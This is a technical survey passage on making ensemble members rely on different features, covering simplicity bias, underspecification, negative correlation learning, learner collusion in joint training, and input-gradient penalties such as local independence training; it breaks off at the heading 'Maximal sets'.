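# Training ensembles whose members rely on different features: input-gradient and representation penalties

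## Why models trained on the same data use the same features

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, trained for the same task. Users can average the members' predictions or choose one member to use. Averaging corrects errors only where members make different errors, and choosing helps only if the members differ. The usual way to obtain several members is to train the same network repeatedly on the same data, each time from new random starting weights. Members produced by these random restarts often rely on the same features, which are properties of the input that help predict the label, so they often fail on the same inputs. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adding to the training loss a penalty that grows when members resemble each other.

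*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with photographs of birds. Suppose that every training photograph labeled "bird" shows a bird's shape against a blue sky, and that no other photograph shows either. A model can then reach perfect accuracy by detecting the shape, the sky, or a mixture of the two. The difference appears only on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data from a different distribution than the training data, such as a photograph of a bird on a lawn. Developers usually split off their test set at random from the same collection as the training set. The test and training data are then independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning separate draws from one fixed distribution, so the test birds have the same blue sky behind them.

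The sky in this example is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) traces this usage to a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, and notes that the field still has no single formal definition of the term. Some researchers instead use the word for any feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt.

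Most of the methods use the input gradient. For a model $f$ at an input $x$, this is the vector $\nabla_x f(x)$ of derivatives of the output with respect to each number in the input. For a photograph, it has one entry per colour value per pixel, and the large entries show where a small change would alter the output most. In the ideal case, a model that relies on shape has large entries around the bird, and a model that relies on the background has large entries in the sky. If two members' gradients are orthogonal (at right angles), the small change that most affects one member has, to first order, no effect on the other. The central question about gradient penalties is whether two such members also use different features in a sense a person would recognize, such as "the shape" and "the sky".

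### Simplicity bias

When several features predict equally well, ordinary training tends to produce models that use only the simplest one, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured it on artificial data, where all the predictive features were known in advance and could be ranked by simplicity.

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. In their linear feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut separates the classes. In a *k*-slab feature, the classes alternate along the line in *k* separate bands, which takes *k* − 1 cuts, so a 5-slab feature needs four and a 7-slab feature needs six. The main synthetic dataset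 has 50 dimensions, one linear and 49 with 5 slabs, and any one of them is enough to determine the label. They also built an image version, MNIST-CIFAR, which Teney and colleagues later extended to collages of four tiles. Each MNIST-CIFAR image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always comes with a car and a one with a truck, and the digit is the simpler feature.

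To find out which features a trained network relied on, Shah and colleagues randomized one feature, or one group of features, at a time. In each test example, they replaced the feature's value with one drawn independently of the label and left everything else unchanged. The feature kept its normal range of values but no longer carried any information about the class. With the bird photographs, this would mean pasting a randomly chosen background behind each bird. The table reports AUC, which measures how well the model's outputs separate the two classes, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

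| Dataset | Simplest feature | Other features | AUC with the simplest feature randomized | AUC with all other features randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and 5-slab | 1 linear | 49 5-slab | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab and 7-slab | 1 5-slab | 49 7-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Digit | Photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The synthetic rows cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and the MNIST-CIFAR row covers four standard image classifiers, including ResNet50. Randomizing the complex features left even the networks' raw scores, before any threshold, essentially unchanged. The result also held with 249 complex features and only one simple feature. A fully connected network 2,000 units wide still had an AUC of 1.0 after Shah and colleagues randomized all 249 complex features, and an AUC of 0.5 after they randomized only the simple one.

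When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy with the complex ones, so neither a lack of capacity nor a lack of data explains the reliance on the simple feature. One of the image classifiers, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% on the car and truck photographs alone. Changing the optimizer, the activation function, the dropout rate or the scale of the starting weights did not remove this reliance either. Shah and colleagues also analyzed networks with one hidden layer on a reduced version of the data, with one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and otherwise noise. They proved that after a constant number of training steps, the weights on the linear coordinate exceed those on the slab coordinate by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The slab weights hardly move from their starting values.

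The bias can also lower accuracy on i.i.d. data. In another experiment, the linear feature was noisy and could give at most 95% accuracy, while each 7-slab feature could give 100%. Fully connected networks of six sizes all reached 94% to 95% test accuracy, and randomizing the noisy feature reduced their accuracy to chance. None of the 180 combinations of training settings tried for each network avoided this result.

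Later results are similar. Yunis (2026), *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the MNIST-CIFAR experiment with Muon, a newer optimizer that gives relatively more weight to less prominent directions in the gradient, and the network still did not use the photographs. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes another study from the same year, which found that Transformers, the architecture of current language models, have an extreme simplicity bias on artificial Boolean tasks.

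All of these datasets have cleanly separate features, which natural photographs do not, and Shah and colleagues present the extension to other data as a conjecture. There is also evidence that the simplest feature does not always win. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a trained network as the predictor $p$ with the smallest total description length,

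$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the predictor's inaccuracy costs. They tested this on coloured digits, with colour as a simple but less reliable feature and shape as a complex but more reliable one. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had many. Across all their configurations, the dataset size at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the size that the theory predicted.

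On this account, the networks that stayed with the 95% feature may have had too few examples for the better accuracy of a 7-slab boundary to outweigh its complexity. In the bird example, more data would not change the result if shape and sky predict the label equally well. $D$ is then the same for both features, so their totals differ only in $L$, and the simpler feature has the lower total for any number $N$ of such photographs.

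### Why new random seeds do not help

A random seed typically determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, but not the loss or the relative simplicity of the features. Yunis's intuitive explanation is that an example the network already classifies well contributes very little gradient. Once the network can separate the two classes by the sky, little error remains to push the weights towards shape. A new seed changes the outcome only if it changes which feature the network learns first, which is unlikely when one feature is much simpler than the other.

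Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on two datasets. The first combined noiseless 7-slab features with a linear feature so noisy that it allowed only 75% accuracy. Every network used the linear feature and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 members all stayed at 75%. The second dataset had only 5-slab features, all equally simple, and networks with different seeds used different coordinates. Single networks reached about 75% because the training set was deliberately small, and ensembles of 5 and 10 members improved on them by about 15% and 20%. New seeds therefore spread members across equally simple features, but do not make any member use a more complex one.

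Better-chosen starting weights help somewhat. Shah and colleagues took a network that already relied on 7-slab features, mixed its weights with random ones, and continued training on data that included a linear feature. When the trained weights made up half of the mixture or less, the final network used only the linear feature. Even with no random weights mixed in, the final network used the linear feature alongside the 7-slab features.

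*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar failure of random restarts on two-dimensional data with large gaps between the points. Very different boundaries classify all the training points correctly, but the restarts produced essentially identical models.

Seeds matter more on natural data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports on 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers trained identically except for the seed. Their accuracy on the standard ImageNet test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Pairs of models disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a test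 set that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

Their language experiments come closer to identifying a feature that a person could name. They trained 100 versions of a sentence-similarity model, using 5 pretraining seeds and 20 fine-tuning seeds for each. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the task. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender far more than others.

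These findings are compatible with the synthetic ones if natural data contain many features of similar simplicity, as the dataset with only 5-slab features did. Shah and colleagues suggest that ordinary ensembles gain accuracy in practice by combining simple, noisy features such as colour and texture rather than by learning complex ones such as shape. If so, a developer who trains 50 bird classifiers from different seeds may get 50 different mixtures of colour and texture, and no model that relies on shape.

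### What identically distributed data leave open

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with nearly equal accuracy on held-out i.i.d. data. The bird photographs are an extreme case. If a second person labelled the same collection but meant "blue sky" by "bird", the two people would produce identical labels. The training procedure would then give them both the same model, which must be wrong for one of them on a photograph of a bird on a lawn. Collecting more photographs from the same source would not help, because the two sets of labels would still match.

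Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, put this formally. For a data distribution $p$, they define the set of near-optimal models as

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the expected loss of $f$ on $p$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, any two models in the set make nearly identical predictions on data from $p$. A held-out validation set from $p$ therefore cannot separate them any better than the training set can. What decides between them is the inductive bias of the procedure, meaning whatever makes it favour one fitting model over another, and simplicity bias favours the sky. Teney and colleagues conclude that the missing information has to come from outside the i.i.d. data, for example from a small OOD validation set, from pairs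 of examples that differ in one respect, or from a person who knows that the task is about birds.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the shortcut is more accurate on the training distribution than the intended features are. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so the most accurate model for those images has to use the ink. Penalties that make ensemble members differ while keeping each one accurate are best suited to cases in which a model that relies on the intended feature loses little or no training accuracy.

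### The task and the places where difference can enter

The task, then, is to train several accurate models that use different features, with nothing beyond the ordinary labelled examples. The developer has no group labels (a note of which photographs contain sky, say), no division of the data into environments such as different cameras or places, and no samples from the domain where the model will eventually run. Methods that make members disagree on unlabelled target data, such as the one Lee and colleagues propose, solve a different problem, because those data can already contain birds without sky. Most of the methods that train members together minimize a loss of the form

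$$\sum_m \mathcal{L}(f_m) + \lambda \sum_{\ell \ne m} S(f_\ell, f_m).$$

The first sum keeps each member $f_m$ accurate on the training data. The function $S$ measures how similar two members are, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that similarity is penalized. The method succeeds if at least one member relies on the intended feature. Extra information is needed only after training, to identify that member. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives some reason to think the approach can work. Its constraint, which forced models to implement different functions, uncovered predictive features that standard training had missed.

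The main design choice is what $S$ compares. It can compare predictions, but a shape model and a sky model give the same correct answer on every training photograph. It can instead compare input gradients, which can differ even when the answers match because the models may respond differently to small changes in a photograph. A penalty can also act on internal representations, the values a network's hidden layers compute, and discourage one member's values from being predictable from another's.

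Developers can also make models differ by training them one after another. They train the first normally, identify what it relied on, and penalize or block that in the next. Yunis did this on MNIST-CIFAR by blocking the main weight directions of earlier networks, and after several rounds the new networks began to rely on the photographs of cars and trucks.

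## Penalizing agreement in predictions: negative correlation learning and its limits

The simplest similarity function $S$ compares the members' outputs. The argument for this comes from regression, where each member predicts a number and the ensemble outputs the average.

### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between the error of an average and the disagreement among its members. Let $M$ members predict $f_1, \dots, f_M$ for an input with target $t$, and let $\bar f$ be their average. Each member's error splits into two parts, $f_i - t = (f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - t)$. Squaring this and averaging over the members produces a cross term proportional to $\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)$, which is zero because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

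$$(\bar f - t)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2 .$$

The squared error of an ensemble's average prediction equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread, measured as the average squared distance of their predictions from the ensemble's. Krogh and Vedelsby call this spread the ambiguity. Suppose the target is 1 and two members predict 0.6 and 1.2. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average prediction is 0.9 and each member is 0.3 away from it, so the ambiguity is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, which matches the direct calculation, $(0.9 - 1)^2$.

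The ambiguity is never negative, so the ensemble's error never exceeds the members' average error, although it can exceed the error of the best member. The ambiguity also does not involve $t$, so a developer can estimate it on unlabelled inputs. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples. At each step they drew 800 random inputs, labelled the one with the largest ambiguity and added it to the training set. Their five networks reached a lower error this way than with randomly chosen examples.

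The left side of the equation cannot be negative either, so the ambiguity cannot exceed the members' average error. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that when all members fit the same training points closely, both quantities are small at those points. Modern networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, and when all members do, the ambiguity on that data is almost zero.

The decomposition describes one set of trained members at one input. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, relate it to a result by Ueda and Nakano from 1996 about the expected error over random training sets and starting weights:

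$$\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - t)^2] = \overline{\text{bias}}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\overline{\text{var}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)\overline{\text{cov}} .$$

Here $\overline{\text{bias}}$ is the members' average systematic error, $\overline{\text{var}}$ is how much each member's prediction varies from run to run, and $\overline{\text{cov}}$ is how much pairs of members vary together. If the members vary independently, the covariance is zero and averaging ten of them divides the variance by ten, but if they vary identically, the covariance equals the variance and averaging does not reduce it. With ten members the covariance has a weight of 0.9 and the variance 0.1, so in large ensembles most of the possible gain comes from reducing the covariance.

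### Negative correlation learning

Training the members separately does nothing to control the covariance. Liu and Yao therefore trained all the members at the same time with a penalty that links them, a method they described in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999). The loss for member $i$ is

$$e_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_i - t)^2 + \lambda\,(f_i - \bar f)\sum_{j \ne i}(f_j - \bar f).$$

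The deviations sum to zero, so the second term equals $-\lambda (f_i - \bar f)^2$. This term lowers the loss as a member's prediction moves away from the average.

To compute the gradient, Liu and Yao treated $\bar f$ as a constant, although it depends on $f_i$. Brown and colleagues show that this step is inconsistent with the rest of the derivation, but that the resulting training rule is still sound. Up to a constant factor it follows the gradient of

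$$L_\lambda = (\text{average member error}) - \lambda \cdot (\text{ambiguity}).$$

The gradient for each member is

$$(f_i - t) - \lambda(f_i - \bar f) = (1-\lambda)(f_i - t) + \lambda(\bar f - t).$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary independent training, in which each member learns only from its own error. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives joint training, in which every member learns only from the error of the average prediction, as if the ensemble were one large model. In the example with predictions 0.6 and 1.2, independent training raises the first and lowers the second. Joint training raises both because their average, 0.9, is too low, and this moves the second further from the target.

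Values of $\lambda$ above 1 cause training to diverge. By the decomposition, $L_\lambda$ equals the ensemble's squared error plus $(1-\lambda)$ times the ambiguity. When $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the members can lower this loss without limit by moving their predictions apart symmetrically around a fixed average. Brown and colleagues proved a looser bound, $M/(M-1)$, which is 2 for two members and about 1.1 for ten. Beyond it, the loss has no minimum for the common types of network they considered. In their experiments, test error fell steadily as $\lambda$ rose, then increased sharply at a threshold where the weights diverged. For large ensembles, this threshold was close to the bound.

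Below the threshold, the method worked well on small networks. On a pharmaceutical dataset, Brown and colleagues trained 12 networks with six hidden units each, at a strength equivalent to $\lambda \approx 0.92$. The test error was 0.587, compared with 0.769 for the same networks trained independently and 0.601 for Gaussian processes, a strong non-neural method. On the Boston house-price data, however, two older ensemble methods, bagging and boosting, did better. The advantage over independent training also shrank as the networks grew from 2 to 12 hidden units. Brown and colleagues recommend the method for large ensembles of simple networks, whereas people today usually build ensembles from a few complex networks.

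### What changes for classification

Classifiers output labels or probabilities and usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The squared-error identity does not carry over directly, so researchers have proposed many measures of diversity. A simple one is the disagreement measure, the share of inputs on which exactly one of two classifiers is correct. If only the first classifier is right on 8 of 100 images and only the second is right on 6 others, their disagreement is 0.14. *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch) lists other measures, including the correlation between two classifiers' correct answers, the entropy of the members' votes, and the Q-statistic.

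Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared measures of diversity by how well each correlated with the ensemble's accuracy. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood et al., 2023) reports that none proved better than the rest, and proves a theorem that helps explain why. When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, the gap between the members' average error and the ensemble's error depends on the true label, whatever rule combines the members. For example, when three classifiers vote two to one, the amount of disagreement is the same whichever side is right. But voting lowers the error from an average of 1/3 to 0 if the majority is right, and raises it from an average of 2/3 to 1 if the majority is wrong.

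Wood and colleagues show that, for many other losses, the expected loss is exactly the noise plus the average bias plus the average variance, minus a diversity term that does not depend on the label. This decomposition holds only if the ensemble combines its members' predictions with the rule that matches the loss, which is the ordinary average for squared error and the normalized geometric mean of the probabilities for cross-entropy. Taking that geometric mean is the same as averaging the networks' raw scores (logits) before converting them to probabilities.

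Most ensembles average probabilities instead, which can greatly change how much disagreement reduces the loss. Suppose two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.70 and 0.97. With the geometric mean, the ensemble's cross-entropy is 0.085 below the members' average whichever class is correct. With averaged probabilities, the gap is 0.013 if the first class is correct and 0.553 if the second is. Averaging probabilities never gives a higher loss than the members' mean loss, but disagreement reduces the loss far more when the members lean towards the wrong class.

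Wood and colleagues conclude that developers should not try to maximize diversity, because doing so also changes the bias and variance. In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, an ensemble of networks with 20 hidden units each was much more diverse than one whose networks had 100. The ensemble of larger networks still had the lower loss, because each network was better on its own.

The same reasoning extends negative correlation learning to other losses. Generalized negative correlation learning, which Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik proposed in 2020, replaces the squared distance from the average with

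$$\tfrac{1}{2}(f_i - \bar f)^{\top} D\,(f_i - \bar f),$$

where $D$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. For squared error this reduces to the ambiguity, but for cross-entropy it is only an approximation. A simpler alternative is to define diversity as the average member loss minus the ensemble loss. This gives

$$L_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\cdot(\text{average member loss}) + \lambda\cdot(\text{ensemble loss}),$$

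which again runs from independent training at 0 to joint training at 1.

### Learner collusion

Joint training minimizes the quantity that developers measure at test time, so one might expect it to give the best ensembles. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023), tested this by training ensembles from scratch on ImageNet. Independent training won for all eight network types, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. Four of them were:

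| Network | Members | Test accuracy, independent training | Test accuracy, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.1% | 62.7% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.6% | 60.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.3% | 42.7% |

They attribute the failure to what they call learner collusion, in which members acquire errors that cancel in the average. If two identical members predict 0.9 for a target of 1, the ambiguity is zero and the ensemble's squared error is 0.01. Shifting one prediction down by 0.3 and the other up by 0.3 gives 0.6 and 1.2, which raises the ambiguity to 0.09 and the members' average squared error from 0.01 to 0.10. The ensemble has gained no information, and its error is still 0.01 because the average prediction is still 0.9.

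If the members' predictions shift by $\delta$ in opposite directions, the loss $L_\lambda$ equals $0.01 + (1-\lambda)\delta^2$. Independent training ($\lambda = 0$) penalizes the shift in full, and $\lambda = 0.5$ halves the penalty. At $\lambda = 1$ there is no penalty, so training does not undo the shift. This does no harm on the training data, but on new data the members' errors may no longer cancel, and the ensemble then depends on members that are individually poor.

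Jeffares and colleagues looked for signs of collusion on tabular regression tasks. As $\lambda$ approached 1, the ambiguity on test data jumped, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. They then removed each member's constant offset relative to the ensemble, which leaves the average prediction unchanged. This typically eliminated about half of the ambiguity at $\lambda = 1$, so much of the apparent diversity came from members that predicted too high or too low on every input. When they deleted random subsets of members at test time, the ensemble's error rose sharply for $\lambda$ near 1 but hardly at all for lower values, as one would expect if the members had been cancelling one another's errors.

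These tests used regression, where offsets are easy to isolate. The evidence for image classifiers is less direct. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, jointly trained ensembles had a much larger gap between training and test loss. Accuracy was worst at $\lambda = 1$, but most of the drop occurred near that value. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that partly joint training may still be worth pursuing.

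### Harm to large classifiers

A moderate penalty can also hurt performance. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles of classifiers on four image datasets, using four different terms to encourage or discourage prediction diversity. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Of the 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18s scored 71.5% with independent training, 71.1% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 70.2% at $\lambda = 0.9$. Discouraging diversity left 74% of the large-network ensembles about as accurate as before or better, although it should be harmful if diversity is good in itself.

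Abe and colleagues' explanation is that large networks are already confident and correct on most inputs. If four members all give the correct class a probability of 0.99, their predictions can differ substantially only if at least one member becomes less confident in the right answer. A penalty that affected only mistakes would avoid this, but applying it would require knowing in advance which predictions were mistakes. When they checked which test images the penalty had affected most, they found that an ensemble trained without it would have classified most of those images correctly.

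If this account is right, encouraging diversity should help in regression, where one member's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found that large regression networks can benefit from it. Classifiers trained with label smoothing, which discourages very confident outputs, were also less prone to harm from encouraging diversity. Network size therefore seems to matter mainly because it determines how many predictions are already confident and correct.

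Tests of negative correlation learning itself on image classifiers have also been disappointing. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, applied it to five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10. Training became unstable when the penalty's weight exceeded 0.00001. At that weight, accuracy was 93.4% on clean images and 53.8% on the most heavily corrupted ones, compared with 93.6% and 54.3% without any penalty. Rosales and colleagues used the generalized form with three ResNet-50 members on ImageNet. The networks failed to learn when $\lambda$ was above 0.2, and the explicit diversity penalty did not improve accuracy on corrupted images. Mixing the ensemble's loss with the members' own losses worked better than the penalty on three of four types of corruption.

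One of the penalties that Mehrtens and colleagues tried did help. It penalizes agreement only on images of random noise, not on the real training images. Accuracy on heavily corrupted images rose from 54.3% to 57.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by just 0.3 points. This fits Abe and colleagues' explanation, since the members don't need to be confident about noise. The result shows that disagreement does less harm on inputs that have no correct answer, but it does not show that the members used different features of real objects.

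Abe and colleagues studied only diversity in predictions and excluded methods that act on gradients or internal features. Their results are therefore evidence against forcing classifiers to disagree on training data, but they don't show whether it would help for classifiers that agree on that data to rely on different features.

### When ordinary ensembles are enough

If penalties on predictions rarely help large classifiers, the natural alternative is an ordinary ensemble of random restarts. The bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026) tested when such ensembles can overcome a shortcut. Hidayat placed black digits on photographic backgrounds and gave each digit its own set of $N$ backgrounds, so that the background alone identified the digit during training. In the main test, the same backgrounds appeared with the wrong digits.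 A larger $N$ makes the shortcut harder to learn, because a network must memorize more backgrounds.

With $N = 4$, a single small network scored 37.5% and an ensemble of eight scored 42.1%. With $N = 8$, the ensemble raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%. With $N = 32$ and above, single networks exceeded 91% and averaging added little. As in the seed experiments of Shah and colleagues, averaging helped most when the competing features (here, the background and the digit) were about equally easy to learn, so the outcome varied from run to run.

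At $N = 8$, the ensemble predicted the digit that belonged to the background on 16.3% of test images, down from 26.9%. Hidayat notes that the members' background-driven errors may only have cancelled, without any member relying less on the background. The gain also depended on the loss. Those networks were trained with squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the largest gain at any $N$ was 5.3 points. At $N = 16$, one larger network beat two smaller ones by 25 points with about the same total number of weights.

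On natural images, the accuracy of the individual members seems to matter more than how much they disagree. Abe and colleagues built over 1,000 ensembles from 304 independently trained networks. At equal member accuracy, mixing different architectures helped slightly, but the best ensembles consisted of the most accurate networks, which made very similar predictions. Rosales and colleagues found much the same for 364 ensembles on corrupted images, where the members' average accuracy predicted the benefit of combining them better than any diversity measure they tried. But corruption mostly makes images harder to recognize and does not reverse a shortcut the way Hidayat's test does, so we can infer little from these results about a collection in which every bird has a blue sky behind it.

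### Different outputs and different features

For that kind of data, a penalty on training predictions has a more basic problem than collusion or lost confidence. Models can lower the penalty by responding to the same feature with different strengths. Suppose the target is 1 for a bird and 0 otherwise, and two models respond only to the sky. When the sky is blue, the first outputs 0.6 and the second outputs 1.2. Their ambiguity is 0.09 on every training photograph of a bird, yet both output 0 for a bird on a lawn.

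By contrast, a perfectly accurate shape model and sky model both output 1 for every training bird and 0 for every other training photograph, so their ambiguity is zero on all of them. On the lawn photograph, the shape model outputs 1 and the sky model outputs 0. A developer wants this pair, but it has the same training loss as two copies of the sky model for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so adjusting $\lambda$ within that range cannot lead training to this pair rather than the two copies.

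Real networks can show the same mismatch between outputs and evidence. Rosales and colleagues compared attribution maps, which show how much each pixel matters to a model's prediction. The maps varied less among ResNet-50 members trained to make different predictions than among independently trained networks with different architectures. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the two groups also differ in architecture, but it does show that a penalty on predictions does not guarantee varied evidence.

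A penalty can distinguish the shape model from the sky model only by comparing their outputs on other inputs, such as photographs of birds on lawns, or by comparing something other than outputs. Ross and colleagues used input gradients and compared their method directly with negative correlation learning.

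## Penalizing aligned input gradients: local independence training

A shape model and a sky model give the same answer on every training photograph, but they respond to different small changes in a photograph. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, based a penalty on this difference and called the method local independence training. They wanted to give human experts several simple models to choose from. In a longer 2020 paper, Ross and colleagues used the same penalty for the more conventional purpose of making an ensemble's combined prediction more accurate.

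### From independent outputs to orthogonal gradients

Two models are independent over an input space $\Omega$ if, for inputs drawn uniformly from $\Omega$, knowing one model's output gives no information about the other's. This definition is awkward because the answer depends on the shape of $\Omega$. On the unit square, for example, the functions $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ are dependent, because the sum can be close to 2 only near one corner, where the difference must be close to 0. The same functions are independent on a square turned by 45 degrees.

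Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez were interested in the rules themselves, so they replaced this condition with a local one. Add a very small random change $\delta$ to an input $x$, with the same spread in every direction. Two models $f$ and $g$ are locally independent at $x$ if

$$p\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(x+\delta)\big) = p\big(f(x+\delta)\big)\,p\big(g(x+\delta)\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),\ \sigma \to 0 .$$

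For such small changes, a first-order expansion describes each model well:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x f(x).$$

The change in $f$ is therefore $\delta_f = \delta^{\top}\nabla_x f(x)$, and the change in $g$ is $\delta_g = \delta^{\top}\nabla_x g(x)$. Both are weighted sums of the same Gaussian numbers, so together they follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Their variances are $\sigma^2\|\nabla_x f\|^2$ and $\sigma^2\|\nabla_x g\|^2$, and their covariance is $\sigma^2\,\nabla_x f^{\top}\nabla_x g$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations cancels $\sigma$ and leaves the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

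$$\mathrm{Corr}(\delta_f, \delta_g) = \frac{\nabla_x f^{\top}\nabla_x g}{\|\nabla_x f\|\,\|\nabla_x g\|} = \cos(\nabla_x f, \nabla_x g).$$

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For two jointly Gaussian quantities with correlation $\rho$ it equals $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, so here

$$I(\delta_f; \delta_g) = -\tfrac12 \ln\!\big(1 - \cos^2(\nabla_x f, \nabla_x g)\big).$$

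The information is zero only when the gradients are at right angles, and it grows without limit as they approach the same line. The cosine is defined only when both gradients are nonzero. A model with constant output is trivially independent of every other model but useless as a classifier.

The formula is easy to check on linear models, whose gradients are their weights. Suppose one model has weights $(1, 0)$ and uses only the first input, and another has weights $(1, 1)$. The cosine is $1/\sqrt2$, so $\cos^2$ is 0.5 and the mutual information is $-\tfrac12\ln 0.5$, or about 0.35 nats (half a bit). Replacing the second model with $(0, 1)$ makes both $\cos^2$ and the mutual information zero. If the two inputs have the same sign in every training example, all three models classify the training data identically, so a penalty on agreement between predicted labels would be the same for both pairs.

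Ross and colleagues also describe the condition in terms of extrapolation. The short step of length $\epsilon$ from an input $x$ that raises $g$ the most points along $\nabla_x g$. To first order, this step changes $f$ by $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x f\|\cos(\nabla_x f, \nabla_x g)$. If the gradients are orthogonal, this change is zero, so two models that agree at $x$ begin to differ as soon as the input moves in that direction.

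### The loss

For $M$ members with parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$, the 2018 version of the method minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}(\theta_m \mid x, y) + \lambda \sum_{a<b} \cos^2\!\big(\nabla_x f_{\theta_a}(x),\, \nabla_x f_{\theta_b}(x)\big)\right].$$

The first sum is the ordinary cross-entropy of each member. The second adds the squared cosine for every pair of members, averaged over the training inputs. Squaring penalizes opposite gradients as much as identical ones, which follows from the derivation, since two outputs that always move in opposite directions are perfectly dependent. The squared cosine is also at most 1, whereas the mutual information has no upper limit.

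Ross and colleagues add a small constant, $10^{-6}$, to the denominator of the squared cosine to avoid dividing by zero. They also take gradients of the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rather than of the probability $p$. Without the constant, this choice would not affect the penalty, because the two gradients differ only by the positive factor $p(1-p)$ and so point the same way. The constant makes the choice matter a great deal when members are confident. If two members both give a probability of 0.9999, that factor is about 0.0001 for each. If their log-odds gradients have length 1, the product of the squared lengths of their probability gradients is about $10^{-16}$. The added constant is far larger, so a penalty computed from probability gradients would almost vanish even if the members were identical.

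They recommend choosing $\lambda$ so that the weighted penalty and the cross-entropies start at a comparable size, and used $\lambda = 0.1$ in all their experiments. With two members, the weighted penalty is then at most 0.1. An undecided classifier has a cross-entropy of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so early in training the prediction loss is much larger than the penalty. As the members learn the training data, their cross-entropy approaches zero, and a small penalty can determine which of the many accurate solutions training reaches.

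### Maximal sets

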